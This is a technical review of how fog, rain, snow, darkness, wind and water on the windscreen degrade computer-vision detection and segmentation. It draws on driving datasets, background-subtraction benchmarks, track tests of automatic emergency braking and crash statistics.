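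Fog takes the longest to record because it is so rare. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) put thick fog at 0.01% of typical driving in North America. At that rate, a car would have to drive 10,000 km to record one kilometre in thick fog. BDD100K, a large driving dataset from Berkeley, has pixel-by-pixel labels for 10,000 images, and only 23 of them show fog.

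### The same streets in clear and bad weather

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, set out to fill this gap with 4,006 labelled street images, split almost equally between fog, rain, snow and night. They built the dataset as follows:

1. Drive a route in Switzerland under one adverse condition only, such as fog in daytime without rain or snow.
2. Drive exactly the same route on a clear day.
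3. Use the camera's GPS readings to pair each adverse frame with a clear frame from nearly the same spot. The software matches the two whole series of positions at once, because matching each frame to its nearest neighbour works less well where a route loops back on itself.
4. Pick out adverse frames at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, and label every pixel.

ACDC contains only the stretches of recording where the weather was intense, so it tests vision in severe weather rather than on an average wet day.

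The labelling has two stages. In the first, an annotator sees only the adverse picture and leaves blank any pixel that could belong to more than one class. In the second, the annotator also sees the paired clear picture and the video around the adverse frame, and can fill in the blanks and correct mistakes. The clear picture shows where the pavement ends under the snow but not where a pedestrian stood on the snowy day, so the annotator relies on the video for anything that moves. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,200 hours for the whole dataset.

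Sakaridis and colleagues call the pixels whose label changed between the two stages the invalid region. A person could not reliably identify these pixels from the adverse picture alone. The division helps to separate brittleness, where a network mislabels a pixel that a person could identify, from errors where the information may not have been in the picture. The ordinary mIoU counts both kinds of error alike, so ACDC has a second task, in which the network must give a confidence for every pixel. The scoring rewards high confidence in valid regions and low confidence in invalid ones. A car can slow down for a region that its network marks as uncertain, but it won't if the network has confidently labelled that region as empty road.

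Pixels that are still unclear after the second stage of labelling get no label and don't count in the score. If fog hides a distant car in every frame of the video, a network isn't penalised for missing it. Datasets labelled by eye therefore tend to understate the harm done by the thickest weather.

The first scores were low. A network trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of street images from clear days, had an mIoU of 38.0 on ACDC. It scored about 71 for cars, 43 for people and 44 for the sky. The sky score is the most revealing because the sky is large and easy to see. But it is black at night and pale grey in fog, and Cityscapes has neither. SIM, a method that also trains on the adverse-condition images but without their labels, raised the sky score to 80.6, so the images did contain the information needed to recognise it. However, SIM lowered the score for pavements from 26.2 to 6.8.

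FDA, which alters the clear training images to resemble the adverse ones, reached an overall mIoU of 45.7. Several rival methods did worse than the network trained without bad-weather images. Sakaridis and colleagues concluded in 2021 that good results required labelled images taken in the adverse conditions. Newer networks have probably improved on these scores, but the pattern fits the view that more varied data is the remedy.

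### Four sensors in the same fog

To study how different sensors fail, Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019 and labelled every hundredth frame. Even in a northern winter, they got only about 1,000 frames each in light fog (visibility under 1 km) and dense fog (under 100 m), compared with 5,500 clear frames and 4,000 in snow or rain. They also recorded in a fog chamber, where they could hold the visibility at 30, 40 or 50 m. At 30 m, an object 20 m away keeps only 14% of its contrast, according to Koschmieder's equation.

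| Sensor | What it does | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Records whatever light is around | Darkness, low sun, loss of contrast in fog |
| Lidar | Times the return of laser pulses | Fog and snow send the pulses back early |
| Radar | Sends out radio waves about 4 mm long | Coarse resolution, in fog or out of it |
| Gated camera | Fires a laser flash and opens its shutter after a delay | No colour |

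The lidar's performance degraded most in fog. Its range was 100 m or more on a clear day, but no more than 25 m when visibility fell below 50 m. Fog hardly scatters radar waves because they are much longer than the droplets are wide, but this car's radar could only separate directions at least one degree apart. One degree spans 87 cm at a distance of 50 m, so a pedestrian beside a parked van can merge with it in the radar data.

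The gated camera uses timing to exclude light scattered back by nearby fog. Light takes about 333 nanoseconds to travel to an object 50 m away and back, but only 67 to return from a droplet at 10 m. If the shutter opens 300 nanoseconds after the light is emitted, the glow from the nearby fog has already passed, and the picture contains mostly light from further away. Fog still weakens light travelling to the object and back, so the method has a limited range.

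Bijelic and colleagues call these failures asymmetric because the same weather can blind one sensor and barely affect another. This causes problems for a network trained in good weather, where the camera and lidar always agree and the network never has to learn which one to rely on. In bad weather, existing methods for combining sensors could do worse than a single sensor.

Their own network weights each sensor by the entropy of its readings, a measure of how varied they are. Fog can turn parts of a camera image a uniform grey, which has low entropy, so the network gives the camera less weight in those parts. They trained it only on clear-weather data, and it beat existing methods by more than 8 points of average precision in hard scenes. Entropy is only a rough guide, since random noise also has high entropy, but the result suggests that a network can cope with weather absent from its training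 data if another sensor still captures the necessary information.

### Detectors trained only on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five more recent detectors, using only camera images. They trained the detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without further training. They measured mAP for cars, buses, trucks and people with a lenient rule, under which a box counts as a hit if its overlap with the real object is at least half of their union.

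The last two columns below are for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five models. The final column was recalculated from the published class scores.

| Condition | Loss of mAP, range over five detectors | YOLO11m, all four classes | YOLO11m, cars and people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0 to 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Rain | 19 to 35% | 24% | 14% |
| Snow | 16 to 24% | 24% | 4% |
| Night | 50 to 63% | 54% | 27% |

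Buses and trucks account for nearly three-quarters of YOLO11m's loss in mAP at night, although the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. They have this much influence because mAP gives each class equal weight. YOLO11m's score for trucks fell by 91% at night, but that figure is based on just those 22 trucks. For cars and people, the loss is still serious and still largest at night.

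The fog result looks suspiciously good, since fog should clearly reduce contrast and the fog in ACDC was thick enough for the researchers to select it deliberately. One reason may be that the clear and foggy images come from different datasets. The clear test images from BDD100K average 11 cars each, and the foggy ones from ACDC about 4. Fewer cars usually overlap less, which makes them easier to detect. The other reason, given above, is that cars the annotators couldn't see have no labels. Comparing the four ACDC conditions with each other is therefore safer than comparing any of them with clear weather. Even then, the rain figures contain an unexplained discrepancy. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images, but ACDC as published in 2021 has 500 with public labels.

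They also checked whether each detector's confidence matched how often it was right. The average gap between the two stayed below 0.03 in all conditions for the three YOLO models, but for DETR, a transformer, it grew from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. YOLO's small gap offers limited reassurance, because the measure covers only the boxes a detector draws and leaves out any pedestrians it misses.

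### Rain changes the street as well as the picture

A clean experiment would change the nuisance $n$ in $x = g(s, n)$ and hold the scene $s$ fixed, but real rain changes both. People put up umbrellas and hoods, cyclists stay at home, and drivers slow down and switch on their lights. Wet asphalt reflects brake lights and shop windows, adding bright shapes that aren't on the road when it is dry. Heavy cloud makes an afternoon as dim as dusk. If a detector does worse on the rainy recordings, any of these changes may be responsible.

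ACDC's paired routes keep the place constant, but the camera position varies. The camera sat in front of the windscreen at night and on clear days, and behind it in fog, rain and snow. Each clear picture therefore differs from its rainy counterpart both in the weather and in whether it was taken through glass.

On dirt roads, rain can change which ground is drivable. Alves Ferreira Neto (2022), in *Visual-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning*, trained nine versions of a network to find the drivable area and obstacles on unpaved roads around Salvador in Brazil. In rain their mIoU fell by 8 to 23 points, even though 539 of the about 4,000 training images were rainy. Even in dry weather, such roads differ only slightly in colour and texture from the ground beside them. Mud and puddles presumably make the border harder to find, and may move it.

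Dry-weather scores were a poor guide to choosing a network for rain. The version that did best on dry days, with an mIoU of 77.4, came second to last in rain, with 54.5. The version that did worst on dry days fell only from 71.9 to 63.6 and came first in rain. The exact order may be partly luck, because there were 148 rainy test images and apparently one training run per version.

Alves Ferreira Neto also tested the networks on a purpose-built track, where a pickup truck drove past to raise dust. Dust by day lowered scores by at most about 3 points and darkness by at most 6, but dust at night lowered them by between 9 and 21. For most versions that is far more than the two losses combined, perhaps because the headlamps light up the dust, much as they do fog. He didn't test rain on the track, because the car might have got stuck in the mud.

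### How far away detection stays reliable

A score averaged over a test set says little about whether a car can stop in time. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a measure in metres. For each picture, they multiply the overlap between the network's box and the real object by the network's confidence. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.75 scores 0.6. They then fit a smooth curve for how the average score $y$ changes with distance $x$, and estimate how widely the scores scatter around it. The Perception Characteristics Distance, or PCD, is

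$$\mathrm{PCD} = \max\{x : P(y > y^*) > p^*\},$$

the greatest distance at which the score still exceeds a threshold $y^*$ with a probability above $p^*$. Suppose that the scores at 60 m average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance of exceeding 0.5 is then 69%. That is good enough if $p^*$ is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. Because the answer depends so much on the thresholds, Jiang and colleagues also average the PCD over many combinations of them.

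They recorded a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test track in Virginia, at distances from 4 to 250 m, with towers that spray artificial rain. The same two targets appear under every condition, so traffic and place can't explain the differences. These are the average PCDs for the car:

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 m | 57 m | 4 m |
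| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | 30 m |
| YOLOX | 73 m | 52 m | 24 m |
| DyHead | 71 m | 66 m | 22 m |
| GLIP | 60 m | 43 m | 37 m |

The ranking of the models again changes with the conditions. Deformable DETR had the longest range on a clear day and by far the shortest on a rainy night, while GLIP went from last to first. The average range of the five models fell from 80 m on a clear day to 61 m in daytime rain and 23 m in rain at night. The experiment didn't include a clear night, so we can't tell how much of the drop at night was due to darkness alone.

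The dummy was much harder to detect, with an average detection distance of 22 m on a clear day, 19 m on a rainy day and 12 m on a rainy night. Switching on streetlights increased the average for the car from 23 to 29 m but reduced it for the dummy to 7 m. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry, which made it easier to see in pilot tests, so a real pedestrian in a dark coat might be even harder to detect.

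For comparison, the formula that Vassilev and colleagues used gives a stopping distance of about 51 m on wet asphalt at 48 km/h. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the average PCD includes very demanding thresholds and a car might brake on a much weaker detection. The measure also depends on how hard it was raining, which Jiang and colleagues report inconsistently, giving 64 mm an hour in their main text but 20 and 40 mm an hour in their supplement.

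The measure can rank models differently from the usual metrics. On the rainy night, DyHead had a higher average precision than GLIP, but GLIP's scores were higher and steadier, and its reliable range was 37 m, compared with 22 m for DyHead.

### Weather compared with shape, pose and background

*OOD-CV-v2* can help test whether networks lose more performance from weather than from other unfamiliar changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, boats and chairs, each differing from the training images in only one respect. They searched the web for unusual combinations and discarded by hand any picture that differed in more than one way. For partial occlusion, they used software to paste animals, plants and people over the objects.

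The tests covered naming the object, drawing a box around it, and estimating which way it faces. In the table, "ordinary" means new images similar to those in the training set.

| What is unfamiliar | Naming (ResNet-50), accuracy | Finding (Faster R-CNN), mAP | Direction (a ResNet-50 model), accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary) | 83.9 | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| Shape | 68.7 | 34.9 | 43.5 |
| Pose | 76.1 | 30.4 | 45.2 |
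| Texture | 67.6 | 34.6 | 51.4 |
| Background | 65.1 | 27.0 | 50.8 |
| Weather | 71.5 | 28.3 | 49.5 |
| Occlusion | 58.5 | 10.0 | 41.6 |

Weather lowers scores by 12 or 13 points in every column. An odd shape, texture or background does more harm than weather when the task is naming objects, but when the task is finding them, only the background does more harm of these three. The groups don't perfectly isolate each factor. A car in a snowstorm has snow on its roof and a white field behind it, so its shape, texture and background have all changed a little. The photographs in each group also show different cars.

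Zhao and colleagues then trained the networks with strong data augmentation. AugMix, which blends a photograph with heavily altered copies of itself, raised accuracy at judging direction in bad weather from 49.5% to 55.6%. It did about as well for new textures but changed almost nothing for new shapes and poses. PixMix, a related method, raised accuracy at naming objects in bad weather from 71.5% to 75.6%, again with no real change for new shapes and poses. This makes sense, because these methods change colours and patterns but leave the object's outline alone. The gains were less limited to weather and texture when the task was finding objects. There, PixMix raised the mAP in bad weather from 28.3 to 34.7 but also added 2 or 3 points for new shapes and poses.

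Generic augmentation, which does not model rain or fog, recovered about half of the performance the detector had lost in bad weather. However, training on images repainted in artistic styles slightly lowered classification accuracy in bad weather. By contrast, NeMo, a network with a built-in three-dimensional model of the object, clearly outperformed the ordinary network for estimating an object's orientation on new shapes and poses, but barely did so in bad weather.

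Zhao and colleagues also measured whether nuisances interact, which matters for the argument about combinations. For naming, bad weather lowers accuracy by 12.4 points and an unusual pose lowers it by 7.8. If these losses added up, accuracy with both would be 63.7%, but it was 51.4%. For finding, adding the losses predicts an mAP of 18.1, but the measured value was 8.9. The losses for direction were closer to additive, with a measured 28.1% against a predicted 32.3%. A network that has learned about fog and overturned cars separately may therefore still fail on an overturned car in fog. However, the photographs with two nuisances are different from those with one, so some of the extra loss may come from harder pictures.

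### Drops on the glass

None of the rain scores above measures how much of the loss came from drops on the lens or windscreen. ACDC's rainy pictures probably contain many such drops, since they were taken through the windscreen, but rain is a single category, so a picture with a clean windscreen and a wet road counts the same as one with a drop in front of a cyclist. WildDash 2, another road dataset that Zhao and colleagues describe, divides its images more finely, into ten hazards including overexposure and reflections inside the car.

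The effect of drops should be measured separately, because a single drop can hide much of a pedestrian while hardly affecting a score averaged over the whole frame. In the earlier example, a drop 4 mm wide sits on a windscreen 300 mm in front of a camera with a 2 mm aperture. If that camera had the same resolution and field of view as the one Bijelic and colleagues used, the drop would completely block a region about 18 pixels wide. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 m away would be about 27 pixels wide, so the drop could block two-thirds of the pedestrian's width and blur the rest.

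Measuring the effect requires two pictures of the same scene, one through wet glass and one through dry. Such pairs can also train networks that remove drops from images. A single camera on a tripod can photograph a still scene through a dry pane and then a wet one, which keeps the viewpoint fixed but rules out traffic. Two cameras side by side, one of them wet, can record moving traffic but see it from slightly different places. The stereo cameras on Bijelic and colleagues' car had lenses 20 cm apart, so an object 20 m away shifts by about 27 pixels between the two pictures. As with the one-pixel shifts, the comparison would need a baseline from two dry cameras.

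The occlusion test in OOD-CV-v2 gives a rough idea of how much harm the core of a drop can do. Pasted animals, plants and people covered 40 to 60% of each object, and the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 40.6 to 10.0, the largest loss from any single nuisance. Training with PixMix raised the score only to 18.5. A 4 mm drop 50 mm from the lens hides a similar share of a car 30 m away, blocking a circle 1.2 m across, or about 40% of the car's back. A blurred drop might do less damage than the pasted images, because a pasted dog has sharp edges and is itself something to detect, and the software also covered parts of the background.

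## Video evidence: scenes and cameras moved by wind

Wind makes leaves, flags and waves move in place, makes the shadows of branches flicker on the ground, and carries spray, dust and litter across the view. It also shakes cameras on poles and pushes drones around, so the whole picture can move even when nothing in the scene does. A single frame taken in a strong wind often looks ordinary, so wind mostly affects systems that work from video, especially those that detect objects by looking for changes between frames.

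The simplest motion detection systems use frame differencing, which subtracts each pixel's previous brightness from its current one and flags large differences. A branch swinging in front of a bright sky may lower a pixel's brightness from 200 to 60, just as a person walking past might. A shaking camera causes similar changes along every sharp edge in the picture. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees, or 32 pixels per degree, tilting its pole by a tenth of a degree shifts the picture by about 3 pixels. Software can partly undo that shift by realigning the frames, but no single shift can realign a tree, because its leaves all move differently.

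Whether the movement is a nuisance depends on the task. In *A Novel Video Dataset for Change Detection Benchmarking*, Goyette, Jodoin and colleagues (2014) count people, animals and vehicles as moving objects but exclude waves, moving shadows, and wind-shaken trees, flags and light poles.

### A pixel that is sometimes leaf and sometimes sky

Background subtraction compares each frame with a model of the empty scene instead of with the previous frame. Using each pixel's average value as the model fails in wind. A pixel that shows sky (200) half the time and leaf (60) the other half averages 130, a value it never takes. With a narrow tolerance around 130, the system flags the pixel in every frame. The pixel's standard deviation is 70, so a tolerance of 2.5 standard deviations runs from −45 to 305, and the system never flags anything there.

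Stauffer and Grimson (1999), in *Adaptive background mixture models for real-time tracking*, gave each pixel several bell curves, or Gaussians, so that it could have more than one normal colour. They used three to five per pixel. Each curve has a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a weight $\omega$, which is roughly the share of recent frames that it accounts for. For each new value $X$, the method works as follows:

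1. Look for a curve whose mean is within 2.5 standard deviations of $X$.
2. Change every weight to $(1-\alpha)\,\omega + \alpha M$, where $M$ is 1 for the matching curve and 0 for the others. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast the model forgets.
3. Move the matching curve's mean to $(1-\rho)\,\mu + \rho X$ and its variance to $(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2 + \rho (X-\mu)^2$, where $\rho$ is $\alpha$ times the height of the curve at $X$.
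4. If no curve matches, replace the least probable one with a wide, low-weight curve centred on $X$.
5. Rank the curves by $\omega/\sigma$, which favours colours that are common and steady. Go down the list until the weights add up to more than a threshold $T$. Those curves are the background, and a pixel that matches none of them is foreground.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.01, $T$ is 0.8 and the new value is 66.

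| Curve | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight before | Weight after | $\omega/\sigma$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 200 | 5 | 0.650 | 0.644 | 0.129 |
| Leaf | 60 | 8 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.038 |
| Leftover | 120 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.002 |

The value matches the leaf curve, whose mean hardly moves (to 60.002) because $\rho$ is only about 0.0004. The sky's weight is below the $T$ of 0.8, but sky and leaf together reach 0.95, so both count as background and the method ignores the leaf. A jacket with a brightness of 130 matches only the leftover curve, so the method flags it. If $T$ were 0.5, only the sky would count as background, and the method would flag every leaf.

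When the pixel accepts two colours, a dark coat with a brightness of 62 matches the leaf curve and disappears. Learning the second colour also takes time. Suppose the pixel has shown only sky until the wind rises, and a leaf then covers it half the time. After $n$ frames, the sky's weight is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.99^n$, and the leaf joins the background when this drops below 0.8, after 51 frames. If a person stops in front of the sky instead, they cover the pixel in every frame, so the sky's weight falls as $0.99^n$ and the person joins the background after only 23 frames. At the 11 to 13 frames a second that Stauffer and Grimson achieved, these times are about 4 seconds and 2 seconds. A smaller $\alpha$ lengthens both in proportion, so the motionless person joins the background before the leaf at any learning rate.

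Stauffer and Grimson ran their system almost continuously for 16 months, including in rain and snow. They report that it reduced the effect of swaying branches, but they don't compare its errors on calm and windy days. They list fast changes in lighting among its weak points and give partly cloudy, windy days as an example, evidently because wind moves the clouds.

### CDnet and its two windy trees

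Goyette and colleagues built CDnet, a set of 31 videos in which people marked the moving objects pixel by pixel. They scored 29 methods by the F-measure, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, counted here over pixels instead of boxes, as $2PR/(P+R)$. These are the medians over the 29 methods:

| Videos | F-measure | Background pixels wrongly flagged | Object pixels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
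| Baseline (easy scenes) | 0.87 | 0.3% | 13% |
| Dynamic background | 0.65 | 0.9% | 20% |
| Camera jitter | 0.69 | 1.8% | 27% |

An error rate of 0.9% on background pixels produces many false detections because background fills most of a typical frame. In a frame of 100,000 pixels with a car that covers 1,000, the dynamic-background rates give 800 correct pixels and 891 false ones, so more than half of the flagged pixels are not part of the car. The baseline rates give 870 correct pixels and 297 false ones. Videos in which objects stop for a while and then move again were harder still, with a median F-measure of 0.51, as expected from the example of the motionless person.

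Some methods handle a moving background much better than others. *Sample-based integrated background subtraction and shadow detection* reports scores for ViBe, which compares each pixel with a sample of its past colours, and for DPGMM, a mixture model that automatically chooses how many Gaussian curves to use. ViBe scored 0.87 on the baseline videos and 0.57 on the dynamic-background videos, while DPGMM scored 0.93 and 0.81.

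Only two of the six dynamic-background videos show trees in the wind. Two others show fountains, and two show boats on shimmering water. One of the four camera-jitter videos was filmed indoors, where wind is an unlikely cause. *CDnet 2014* (Wang, Jodoin and colleagues, 2014) added 22 videos, but all in five new categories, so the evidence on moving backgrounds and shaking cameras still comes from ten videos.

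### Networks that have already seen the scene

Neural networks later topped the CDnet rankings, often after training on frames from the test videos. In *Deep Background Subtraction with Scene-Specific Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Braham and Van Droogenbroeck trained a network on labelled frames from the scene they tested it on. Other researchers trained on 200 hand-picked frames from each test video. This makes some sense for a fixed camera, whose owner could label a few frames once. But CDnet's videos last ten minutes at most, so the training and test frames probably show similar wind, and a high score is weak evidence of how well the network would perform in a later storm.

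Tezcan, Ishwar and Konrad (2019), in *BSUV-Net*, retrained FgSegNet v2, then the best performer on CDnet 2014, without any frames from the test videos. They compared it with older methods and their own network, BSUV-Net. All the F-measures below are for unseen videos.

| Method | Baseline | Dynamic background | Camera jitter | All 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FgSegNet v2, retrained | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
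| BSUV-Net | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PAWCS (no neural network) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| IUTIS-5 (five methods combined) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| IUTIS-5 with object recognition | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Tezcan and colleagues call the drop in FgSegNet v2's performance huge. The network had apparently learned particular scenes. Wind isn't the main reason for the drop, since the network did about as badly on moving backgrounds as it did overall.

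BSUV-Net receives the current frame and two pictures of the background, one of the empty scene and one that is the median of the previous 100 frames. Another network supplies a map of how likely each pixel is to belong to a person, a vehicle or another typical foreground object. A single frame doesn't show whether a car has been parked there all week, and with the current frame alone, BSUV-Net's overall score was only 0.35.

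Yet BSUV-Net did worse than PAWCS on moving backgrounds and shaking cameras. Tezcan and colleagues blame the median, which is blurred when the background moves. The median also brought back a limitation that Stauffer and Grimson had removed twenty years earlier, because it stores just one value per pixel. A pixel that is usually sky gets a reference of 200, and each passing leaf differs from it by 140.

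The last two rows of the table suggest another remedy. Correcting IUTIS-5 with an object-recognition network raised its score on moving backgrounds from 0.89 to 0.95, without any model of how trees or water move. Recognising objects such as trees may be enough to solve much of this problem, which favours learned recognition over physics. Recognition isn't enough by itself, since Tezcan and colleagues scored only 0.58 overall when they used their recognition map as the sole detector.

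### Camera traps

A camera trap is an unattended wildlife camera that starts recording when a sensor detects a change, usually in infrared radiation. Sun-warmed leaves moving in the wind can set it off. Unlike a missed pedestrian, a false trigger mostly wastes battery, storage and reviewers' time. Counting empty recordings would overstate the effect of wind, since an animal may also leave before the camera starts.

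But recordings without animals can be useful. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025) pairs videos of animal behaviour with real videos of the background to measure how much networks rely on scenery. Subtracting the background from the input helped a network that processes each frame separately, but not two networks built for video. Subtracting it from the networks' internal representations worked better overall, though not for the frame-by-frame network. The experiment tested reliance on scenery, not false triggers, but it suggests that classical background subtraction is a poor fit for modern video networks.

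### Moving backgrounds behind simulated robots

A robot that learns from camera images has to work out which changes in the picture result from its own movements. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) tested this on six simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The researchers placed video clips behind the robot, moved the camera, and changed the colours of objects. The physics of each task stayed the same, so any drop in performance came from vision.

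The best controllers trained without distractions lost half their score when an unfamiliar background made up less than a tenth of the blended image. The loss was apparently the same whether the background was a still picture or a moving video, so the unfamiliar appearance caused it and motion added little.

Training with distractions changed this. Moving backgrounds now gave higher scores than still ones, perhaps because the controllers saw a new picture in every frame instead of one per attempt. For one of the better controllers, QT-Opt with randomly cropped images, these are the shares of its undistracted score that remained when everything moved:

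| Difficulty | Camera only | Colour only | Background only | Product of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 97% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Medium | 52% | 91% | 83% | 39% | 13% |

The distractions did more harm together than their separate effects would predict. The same was true of unfamiliar weather and poses in the photographs that Zhao and colleagues collected. At medium difficulty, the controllers barely outperformed one whose camera faced away from the robot. A moving camera did more damage than a moving background, which would be a problem for drones if the result applied to them. But at medium difficulty the simulated camera moved up to 18 degrees from its usual position in each direction, which is very different from the slight shaking of a camera on a pole.

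The backgrounds were also general footage rather than trees in wind. *AD3* (2024), which studies world models (networks that learn to predict how a scene will change), likewise used driving videos, along with a second moving figure similar to the controlled one. Such tests show that irrelevant motion can disrupt learning, but a swaying branch repeats its motion, unlike a driving video, so it might be easier to learn to ignore.

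### Reading the wind from a flag

People have long judged wind speed by eye, for example with the Beaufort scale. In *Seeing the Wind*, Cardona, Howland and Dabiri (2019) trained neural networks to do the same, using the motion that other systems try to ignore. They filmed a flag and a young magnolia tree in California over 20 days and cut the video into two-second clips. An anemometer on the site measured the true wind speed, averaged over a minute. One network summarised each frame, and a second estimated the wind speed from the sequence of 30 summaries.

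The camera's frame rate and the clip's length limit the wind speeds the method can measure. Air moving at speed $U$ passes a flag of length $L$ in $L/U$ seconds, so the main frequency of the flag's motion is about $U/L$. At 15 frames a second, a camera can follow at most 7.5 cycles a second, which for a 1.5 m flag corresponds to a wind of about 11 m/s. A two-second clip must contain at least one cycle, which sets a lower limit of 0.75 m/s for the same flag. The network did underestimate winds above 11 m/s, and it overestimated light winds.

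Cardona and colleagues trained one version on the full summaries and another after subtracting each feature's average over the clip, which removes whatever stays still. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors, in metres per second, within the range that they considered measurable:

| Test | Full summaries | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Same flag | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| Same tree | 1.29 | 1.47 |
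| Identical flag 3 m away | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| Smaller flag in a wind tunnel | 9.61 | 1.82 |

The first version was slightly better on familiar scenes but useless in the tunnel, where its error exceeded the highest wind speed tested. It had evidently learned to use the still background as a shortcut, and subtracting that background removed most of the failure.

The tunnel result is less impressive than it looks because the three speeds there ran only from 4.5 to 6.6 m/s. A program that always answered 5.6 would have had an error of about 0.9 m/s, though it would have needed to know the range in advance. The tunnel flag was also only 0.37 m long, so the same formula puts the upper limit at 2.8 m/s, below all three speeds. The network's estimates still rose with the wind, so they carried some information about its speed. Cardona and colleagues didn't test the network on a second tree. *Wind speed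 inference from environmental flow-structure interactions* (2020) addressed the problem of swaying trees, and *Visual anemometry* (2023) cites later measurements on eight species of vegetation.

This evidence doesn't show that a detector would find pedestrians more reliably if it knew how trees move. There is much less direct evidence on wind than on light and rain. ACDC alone has about 1,000 labelled images of rain, and experimenters have changed the lamps above a robot while keeping everything else the same. For wind, CDnet has two videos of trees, with no wind speeds. The control tests contain no wind, and their scores date from 2021, so they can't show how the video models and outdoor robots of 2025 and 2026 perform. However, Cardona and colleagues have published clips with measured wind speeds from 0 to 15.5 m/s. Running a current detector on those clips would at least show whether its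 false alarms increase with wind speed.

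## Deployed systems: track tests, crash investigations and sensor choices

A detector's score on a dataset is a weak guide to whether a car will stop in time, because that also depends on the car's wipers, automatic exposure, brakes, often a radar, and a driver who may not be looking at the road. Engineers can test all of this together under controlled conditions on a closed track. Investigators can also study crashes on public roads, though many of the facts are missing.

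### Water on the windscreen

AAA, the American motoring club, tested automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance on production cars in simulated rain in 2021. Automatic emergency braking brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver hasn't reacted, and lane-keeping assistance steers a drifting car back between the lines. According to CarPro's *AAA Heavy Rain Affects Vehicle Safety Systems*, a pump in the cargo area fed a nozzle above the windscreen. The nozzle sprayed all the glass but left the road and tyres dry.

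AAA's test comes close to the experiment that the road recordings lacked, because it put water in front of the camera without changing the scene. AAA's *Rained Out* reports the results at 35 mph and for lane keeping. The 25 mph result comes from a copy of the press release, also titled *Rained Out*, in the local newspaper The Apopka Voice.

| Test with water on the windscreen | Runs that failed |
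|---|---|
| Braking for a stopped car from 25 mph (40 km/h) | 17% |
| Braking for a stopped car from 35 mph (56 km/h) | 33% |
| Staying in the lane | 69% |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. By the formula Vassilev and colleagues used, a car on dry asphalt needs 8.6 m to stop from 25 mph and 16.9 m from 35 mph, excluding reaction time. A system that recognised the stopped car only 12 m away would therefore avoid it at 25 mph but hit it at 35 mph. On wet asphalt, the formula gives 26 m and 51 m. AAA's cars braked on a dry road, so the test probably understates how often they would have crashed in real rain at those speeds.

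Lane keeping may have done worse because painted lines are thin. The 4 mm windscreen drop in the earlier example completely hides a patch about 20 cm wide at 30 m, which is wider than many painted lines but only a ninth of the width of a car. AAA also stamped the windscreen with bugs, dirt and water, which made only a minor difference, perhaps because the camera could collect enough light from around small specks. The percentages pool all the test cars, so they could combine a car that nearly always stopped with one that often didn't.

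Those cars are now at least five years old. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has since run preliminary tests on cars of the 2025 model year. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) reports that the agency found emergency braking still doesn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

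A US rule from 2024 will require much better performance, with braking tests at up to about 62 mph (100 km/h). In November 2026 NHTSA moved to delay the deadline for most carmakers from 2029 to 2031, because the technology had not progressed as much as the agency expected. Jacob points out that the delay is only a proposal and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA completes the change, although Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, treats the delay as settled.

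Emergency braking can also activate when there is no obstacle. Land Line reports that truck drivers have complained of braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with nothing on the road, and some of those trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. Making a system brake on weaker evidence so that it works better in rain will probably also make it brake for more shadows.

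### Half a million rear-end crashes

Track tests cover only a few cars and conditions. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, covered many more in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) by matching equipment records for 98 million cars with police reports of crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023. The matched data included 495,253 crashes in which one car ran into the back of another. PARTS found that the share of striking cars with emergency braking was unusually high on wintry and other slippery surfaces, on curves, and among older drivers.

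Cars with emergency braking can account for an unusually high share of crashes on snow even if the system prevents crashes there, because it may prevent more on dry roads. Suppose that half of all cars have it, and that without it each half would have 100 crashes on dry roads and 100 on snow. If it prevents 50 of the crashes on dry roads and 20 of those on snow, equipped cars account for 50 of the remaining 150 dry-road crashes (33%) and 80 of the remaining 180 snow crashes (44%).

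The result also doesn't show that the camera was at fault. Snow lengthens the braking distance, so even a car with perfect vision would hit more things on it. PARTS couldn't determine whether a system was switched on or working when the car crashed, and didn't adjust for improvements over the nine model years it covered. With half a million crashes, chance explains very little of the pattern, but the police reports contain too little detail about each crash to separate the effects of poor vision and poor grip.

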